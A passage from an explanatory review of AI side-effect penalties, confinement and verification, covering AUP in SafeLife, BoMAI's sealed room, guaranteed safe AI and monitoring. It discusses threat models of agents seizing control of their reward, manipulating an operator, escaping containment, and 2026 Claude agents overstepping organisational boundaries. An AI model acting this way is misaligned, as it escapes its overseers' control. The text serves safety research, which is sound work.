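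The choice of λ also mattered, because the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, and the agent incurred a penalty of λ for losing the ability to earn any auxiliary reward.

As few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. Broken factory equipment, for instance, makes many goals harder to achieve. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals may therefore also preserve its ability to achieve the one its designer should have specified.

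### SafeLife

Those grid worlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life. An agent moves around a grid and adds or removes live cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each live cell it adds in a marked area and 1 point for each red cell it removes. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its score, and a careless agent tends to destroy them.

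To measure side effects, the program runs the grid with and without the agent and averages the positions of the green cells over 1,000 later states. It then calculates how much it would have to move, add or remove to turn one average into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley say that designers shouldn't train agents on this measure, because the agents would learn to protect green cells rather than avoid side effects in general. Agents trained only on the score did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

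In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

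| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward, compared with the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its initial state was simpler than AUP and prevented more side effects in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. But when cells appeared at random, this penalty usually left the agent with no reward. AUP was more useful overall, though Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested their agents on the same levels used for training. In a further experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, and the agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

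### Effects outside the model

AUP protected green cells that the reward left out, but this doesn't show that it would also protect things missing from the model. The green cells were visible to the agent and were part of the input to the network that produced the auxiliary reward. The random rewards in the smaller worlds also covered every state in full.

Suppose the delivery robot's auxiliary rewards depend only on its position and the parcel. The condition of the rug affects neither, so dirtying the rug can't change the robot's ability to earn these rewards. The mud therefore adds nothing to the penalty, no matter how many auxiliary rewards of this kind there are.

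AUP can protect an omitted object if damage to it later limits what the agent can do. Suppose a robot's charging cable runs across the floor but isn't in its model. If the robot damages the cable by driving over it, it will eventually be unable to move. If the robot learned its Q-values from experience that included a few such accidents, driving over that spot would have a low value for most goals, even though the robot has no concept of a cable. If it calculated them from a model that contained neither the cable nor its effects, it would predict no loss. AUP therefore protects an unmodelled object only if the damage affects modelled variables and the agent's estimates reflect this. Harm to other people may well fail the first condition; for example, a car that splashes pedestrians can drive just as well afterwards.

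Even when the rug is in the model, random rewards may not protect it much. Suppose a model has 200 states, the rug is clean in half of them, and each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. A patient robot that can stay in its highest-reward state can expect about 0.995 per step. With the rug dirty, it can reach only 100 states, but its best reward is still about 0.990 on average. It loses only half a per cent, and λ would have to exceed 600 to make it go around the rug. Relative reachability, in contrast, registers the loss of half the states.

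Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggested that when an agent sees only part of the world, a few auxiliary goals related to its work might be enough to limit side effects. An agent that had learned to handle vases and to clean would then avoid breaking vases and making messes. This should help with rugs too, but only if somebody had included cleaning them in its training.

Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise say that these methods assume an adequate representation of the state. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that the need to observe states limits impact measures to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds. AUP has been applied to SafeLife, which has billions of states, so complexity alone doesn't rule it out, but SafeLife's agents could see the cells they damaged.

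### Which changes matter

A designer who has modelled the right variables still has to decide how to compare changes in them. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The system might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't solve this, because the system would just produce less or shut the plant down. The penalty would also discourage good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

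The designer could give toxic waste more weight, but this again requires someone to specify what people value. Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent infer some of what people value from the state in which it finds the world. If people have lived in a house for years and a pale rug in the hall is still clean, they have presumably taken care not to dirty it. The agent can infer this only if it knows how rugs get dirty.

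The stepwise inaction baseline can also prevent an agent from correcting its own harm. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With this baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, since the vase would break if it then did nothing. The penalty is the same whether or not the robot closes the door behind it, so the robot has no incentive from the penalty to close it.

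For tasks with a definite goal state, Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph of the task. With it, the robot could undo changes it made on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, without undoing the consequences of achieving the goal, such as a rescued vase staying intact. They leave open how to handle other tasks.

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car and penalized against this baseline would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. For the drug machine, doing nothing means withholding treatment. A designer can choose a safer baseline, such as following the road or giving the usual dose, but needs expert knowledge for each task. Lindner and colleagues consider the general problem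 unsolved.

An agent with a very detailed model may conclude that it should hardly act. Small movements can change the weather months later, so every action leads to a world that differs from the baseline in countless ways. Coarser variables reduce this problem, but they may leave out something that matters. Lindner and colleagues credit Armstrong and Levinstein with another answer, which is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. The agent's movement may determine whether a particular storm occurs, but the probability of a storm, given what anyone can know, stays about the same. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way, although SafeLife's test measure also compares averages over many states.

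### The cost to useful work

The value of λ determines how much useful work an agent gives up to avoid side effects. A cautious designer might start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values can be very narrow, so a single reduction might take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It generalises AUP to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts λ while the agent operates, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. The guarantees presumably cover only violations that the scoring can detect, so they wouldn't help with a robot whose scores don't account for the rug.

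*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for methods that limit an agent's capabilities. Keeping a trained policy close to an earlier one, or stopping training early, reduces the danger from a wrong reward but also limits what the agent can achieve. The paper calls avoiding this trade-off an important open problem, and suggests that agents might learn people's preferences as they work.

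*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that could do one another favours outside the intended workflow. Some of these favours harmed a team that wasn't present. Penalising such harm cut its rate among "trap" favours by nearly half, from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also moderately reduced the share of favours granted, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents who asked for them fell by the same 7 percentage points.

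*The Helpful Agent Problem* also tested automatic checks that told agents about downstream errors caused by their earlier changes. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. It can alert an agent to effects that its own model missed, which a penalty on predicted harm can't do. But it arrives only after an error has occurred, and only if a check detects the error.

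## Confining an agent to a domain its model covers

The homeowner could also roll up the rug before the robot arrives, so that the robot needs no extra variable, penalty or permission. A hospital does something similar if it uses the drug machine only for patients with healthy kidneys. In both cases, people change the world to suit the model instead of improving the model.

A model's *domain*, in this sense, is the set of values of the omitted variables u for which its predictions are close enough to the truth:

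P(x' | x,u,a) ≈ P(x' | x,a).

An agent stays in the domain only if it starts there and its actions don't move u outside. A patient who arrives with healthy kidneys leaves the drug machine's domain if repeated doses damage them. The delivery robot predicts its route just as well with a rug in the hall, so the owner needs a narrower domain than the one where the model predicts accurately.

### Systematic domains

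Some areas of life suit models better than others. Smith uses the computer scientist Terry Winograd's term *systematic domains* for areas where the relevant objects, properties and relationships are clearly and regularly defined in advance. His examples are bacteria in the blood, warehouse inventories, and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. Negotiation, teaching and anything else that depends on people's intentions are much less systematic. One system can include both kinds of domain. Telephone companies model their lines and connections well, and even predict the volume of calls, but they couldn't model what people say to each other.

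People also make domains systematic. Warehouse managers number the shelves and label the boxes so that a short record can replace a description of the building. But this work is never quite complete. Smith points out that aircraft landing systems combine computers with people, since unforeseen things happen, often because of what other people do.

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is built to drive in, such as certain roads in daylight and dry weather. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) outlines a design for a vehicle that follows a full set of rules in specified scenarios and a smaller set of essential ones everywhere else. The vehicle's world-model covers its components, nearby people and objects, the layout of the road, the time of day and the weather. Monitors check the model's assumptions as the vehicle drives. If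 an assumption fails, a backup system takes over.

The backup is necessary because nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. The backup has its own world-model, which relies on fewer assumptions about the surroundings. For instance, the main system might need to see 100 metres ahead, while the backup needs only 20 metres of visibility and working brakes to pull over slowly when fog arrives.

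Even extensive testing within a domain supports a limited conclusion. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same domain. This is slightly generous, because a vehicle that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. Testers would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95 per cent confident. The result could also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated vehicles once they are used to them, which would put the vehicle outside its tested domain even on the same roads.

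### An agent in a sealed room

A stricter way to confine an agent is to put it in a locked room. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) as a safer relative of AIXI. They argue that a reward-maximiser that was capable enough would take control of whatever determines its reward, then neutralise anyone who could interfere. BoMAI is supposed to have no reason to do this.

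BoMAI's computer is in the room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI earns 0 for any remaining steps. There is also a time limit. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

Suppose an episode has ten steps, and BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after the fourth step and take over the company that owns the computer. BoMAI loses up to 6 points and gains nothing, because every reward it tries to maximize is fixed before the operator gets outside.

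BoMAI also explores cautiously, by sometimes handing a whole episode to a human mentor, who chooses its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor, and the probability of a handover falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

BoMAI has no real reason to affect the world outside its room, but it has to learn this. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell contains, not the number that the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would eventually alter the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both beliefs fit all the evidence, so BoMAI can't learn which is right from more data of the same kind.

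Cohen and colleagues deal with this through BoMAI's prior. Each of its world-models is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode. The prior probability of a model is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1,

apart from a factor that depends on the program. If β is 1/2, needing 20 extra cells makes a model about a million times less probable. A true model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. But if a model makes the reward depend on what the operator does after leaving, it has to work out those later events before it produces the reward. It should therefore need more cells.

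A world-model is *benign*, roughly, if an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that BoMAI caused during that episode. The theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI's preferred model will be benign in every episode after some point. The proof shows that a small enough β almost certainly makes BoMAI settle on models that need no more memory than the true one, and it assumes that any accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that.

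### Which assumptions matter

| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The true environment and the mentor's policy are among BoMAI's hypotheses | Accurate predictions and human-level reward |
| Accurate models that aren't benign need more memory than the true one | The theorem that BoMAI's preferred model becomes benign |
| Information can't leave the room during an episode | The fact that outside influence can't earn BoMAI any reward |
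| Nobody tampers with the computer | All of the results |

The theorem depends mainly on the memory assumption. Without it, a model that gave BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world could be as small as the true one, and no choice of β would reliably exclude it. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the assumption from a public leaderboard of game-playing agents. For ten tasks, they compared the number of variables in the task's state with the width of the smallest neural network that scored above the median. Tasks with more variables generally had wider networks, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 1,600 for one with 24.

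This is weak support, as they acknowledge. Another task with 24 variables needed only 400 units, and the widths come from whatever agents people happened to submit. The comparison also doesn't test whether adding the outside world to an accurate model of one room always takes more memory. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) still rests its safety result on the assumption that it does. The paper also treats BoMAI's world-model as a black box, because the model may contain nothing that people would recognise as a state of the world. So the operators couldn't simply inspect the model to see whether it had become benign.

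A smaller β gives stronger protection in the long run, but it can also prolong the period in which BoMAI's beliefs are wrong. If the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a simpler, false one, a β of 1/2 starts the true model about 693 nats of log loss behind, a gap that its better predictions must close. A β of 1/1000 widens the gap to about 6,900 nats.

The theorem doesn't cover that period. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early, perhaps from episodes led by the mentor, that opening the door ends its rewards. It would probably learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible, but they call it "hand-waving".

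The assumption that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment is realizability again. Although BoMAI is confined to a room, its hypotheses have to cover the whole world because the operator comes and goes between episodes. Nobody could run BoMAI, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. The room stops BoMAI's actions from reaching anything outside that could affect the current episode's rewards, but it doesn't make a small model sufficient.

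Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If sensors detect rising pressure in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only through matter waves, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves. They also assume that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes, or control any emission of particles that pass through glass.

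After the episode, the operator leaves the room with whatever BoMAI wrote. If the operator asked for a pesticide, BoMAI might propose one that works but also kills bees. BoMAI loses no reward if the operator doesn't notice the problem before leaving. It has no incentive to harm or protect the bees, so it may disregard them, as the delivery robot disregards the rug.

Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI will aim for convincing answers, which may not be correct. They don't consider this dangerous, because the operators can experiment, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. They similarly argue that the operator can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving, since BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator. But doing nothing is less useful against bad advice that looks good, since people would build BoMAI to use its answers.

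### What a proof of correctness proves

Someone who can't build such a room might instead try to prove that a program will behave well. Smith objects that a proof of correctness shows only that any system obeying the program will satisfy a specification. People write the program and the specification in terms of the same model, so the proof doesn't establish that the model fits the world. He would rather call the result "relative consistency".

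He illustrates this with a program meant to factor a number C. The specification requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds the requirement that neither number may be 1, and the new version returns −1 and −14. Both versions meet their specifications without giving the factors the programmer wanted.

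Specifying a physical object is harder. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract that requires a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic metre, and limits on power and cost. A cold plastic bag might qualify, as might a refrigerator that hurls projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator, meanwhile, could fail the temperature requirement if the customer unplugged it or put a working toaster inside. The contract would therefore have to define the refrigerator's domain by specifying proper use, which means describing part of the kitchen as well as the refrigerator.

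Smith still values proofs, because trying to write one forces people to state their model clearly and often exposes mistakes. He applies the same criticism to simulation. A simulator is built from a model, so testing a program in it doesn't test whether the model fits the world. One learned model of robot tasks did pass a separate test of that fit, but only because researchers also ran the real robots. Smith hoped there would never be an opportunity for a real test of the missile-defence system that the United States was planning in 1985.

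The philosopher James Fetzer, starting from Smith's paper, identified more models. A specification models a problem, and a program models a possible solution. A high-level programming language models an abstract machine, while a low-level one models a physical machine. On this account, a mismatch could arise inside the computer as well as between the specification and the world.

Ladkin replies that designers can write some of these uncertainties into the specification. Let P be what a system should do when its hardware works. The designers can instead prove

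P, or the hardware has failed.

If P turns out to be false, they know to call a hardware engineer. A specification can include people in the same way, by stating that the system will be safe if the operator follows the manual. Whether the operator will follow it is a separate question. Ladkin mentions that parts of the Airbus A320 flight manual have formal specifications.

This is a useful reply to the claim that rigorous proofs about physical systems are impossible. By the same method, one could prove that either the drug machine is safe or the patient's kidneys are damaged, but the proof wouldn't protect a patient unless somebody checked the kidneys. Smith also warned that specifying a system relative to its operators encourages designers to describe internal actions, such as raising a line by three volts, instead of effects, such as launching a missile only if an attack is real.

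Ladkin agrees that requirements are the weak point, but he thinks people can establish that some are correct, such as the requirement to compute a particular mathematical function. A requirement can even be true by logic alone. For example, any refrigerator, even one without a plug, provably meets the requirement that it either keeps food cold or doesn't. Purely mathematical tasks come closest to a perfectly systematic domain, but Smith's factoring example shows that people can misstate what they want even in these tasks.

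### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with proofs about their effects in the world. They call their family of methods *guaranteed safe AI*. A world-model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world-model. The guarantee might be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

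This makes the model a separate object that other people can examine, though it doesn't remove the gap Smith identified between model and world. It also lets the verifier prove claims about outcomes. Without a world-model, the verifier could prove that a drug machine never prints a number above 5, but not that the machine's doses never poison anyone.

The world-model can be incomplete, but it should include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where possible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them, much as a credal set allows for many probability distributions.

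Suppose a delivery robot needs one second to stop, and its world-model allows a person to move up to 2 metres in any direction in that time. The verifier could require the robot to stay more than 2 metres from everyone. This might be safe without any theory of where people want to go, but the robot could never pass anyone in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. Allowing for a wider range of behaviour in the world-model makes surprises less likely but reduces the number of plans the verifier can approve.

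The designers can also include the chance that the model itself is wrong. If they have reason to think this chance is at most ε at each step, a policy that is proven safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1 per cent, this is 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. But the designer has to estimate ε, and a designer who overlooked the moon at Thule would also have overlooked it when making that estimate.

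The most ambitious version would derive world-models from the laws of physics and prove that each simplification is sound. The specification would also forbid moving the system into conditions where those laws might not hold, which is another form of confinement. Dalrymple and colleagues add that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe.

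### The case against a guaranteed model

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that the guarantee can include uncertainty. They also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such a system is possible, accurate enough world-models must be possible too.

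The existence of a dangerous planner wouldn't show that people could build a model suitable for proving safety. A planner needs to predict only what matters to its plan, and the theorems on general agents show only that we can recover an agent's knowledge of what its goals involve. An AI system could be good at seizing power and still know little about the harm it caused along the way. Its knowledge might also take a form that no person or verifier could read.

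Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and an explicit world-model at least lets outsiders challenge those beliefs. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true, and a formal certificate might lead people to trust them too much.

The specification can also omit something that matters. If it forbids only collisions with people, a verifier could validly prove that the delivery robot meets it, using a model that contains no rug. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that harm is hard to define in general, and they expect faster progress on narrower tasks, such as building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

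*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world-model is safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, plan evaluation, action execution and later updates, so a verifier that examined only the predictions could miss them.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version, which computers can check as the models change. While the agent operates, a verifier would use the symbolic version to detect departures from the specification and help correct them. The paper cites methods that learn models with measurable errors and others that guarantee safe improvements to a policy. These components are encouraging, but the complete system is still a research aim.

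The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pursues the guaranteed approach, and Dalrymple is one of the agency's programme directors. By January 2026 he doubted that complete guarantees would arrive soon enough. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports his view that the most realistic course is technical work to control and mitigate the harms. Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*, a Romanian account of the same interview with The Guardian, reports that he blamed economic pressure for the lack of time and that he develops systems to protect the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as energy networks.

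The 2024 paper already called for a mixture of methods and said partial successes would be useful, so his remarks aren't a complete reversal. They do suggest that even a leading advocate expects people to rely, for now, on systems without full guarantees. But they are a forecast about timing and don't show whether the programme's methods work.

### Detecting that the agent has left its domain

A guarantee that holds only within a domain is of little use if nobody can tell when the agent has left that domain. The designs differ a good deal in what would show that the agent has left.

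| Design | What could reveal a departure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights with fixed timing | Nothing in the lights themselves | A tractor still crossing |
| Automated vehicle with monitors | A failed check of a stated assumption | A change that nobody thought to check for |
| BoMAI | A rise in pressure between the walls | A world-model that isn't benign |
| Program with a proof of correctness | Nothing in the proof itself | A specification that doesn't match what people want |
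| Guaranteed safe AI | Observations that contradict the world-model | Harm that the model and the specification both omit |

A monitor can directly measure a variable that the agent's model omits. A kidney test on admission would keep unsuitable patients away from the drug machine, even if the machine's model had no variable for kidneys. Regular tests during treatment could also catch kidney damage caused by the drug. Somebody has to know that kidneys matter, but a test that sends patients elsewhere can be much simpler than a model that calculates the right dose for them.

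A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. The drug machine's model predicts that 7 per cent of its doses will fail. Suppose the hospital suspends the machine if at least 5 of the first 20 doses on a ward fail. This rule would cause a false alarm on about 1 per cent of ordinary wards. On the ward where 36 per cent of doses fail, it would detect the problem about 90 per cent of the time. The rule would work without anyone knowing that kidneys matter, but about seven of the 20 patients would already have had an unsafe dose.

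Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring, with a switch to the backup system if observations contradict the world-model. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. The time limit takes effect even if no monitor detects a problem. But if the new verification uses the same faulty model, it can miss the same mistake.

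An agent might notice the boundary on its own, but of the three Claude models that got into real organisations' systems in 2026, only one stopped because it noticed. A boundary that exists only in a prompt depends on how the agent interprets it, whereas BoMAI's pressure sensors would work whatever BoMAI believed.

If somebody put a rug back in the hall, none of the checks on the delivery robot's predictions would protect it, because those predictions would still come true. The owner would need to point a camera at the floor or go and look at the rug.
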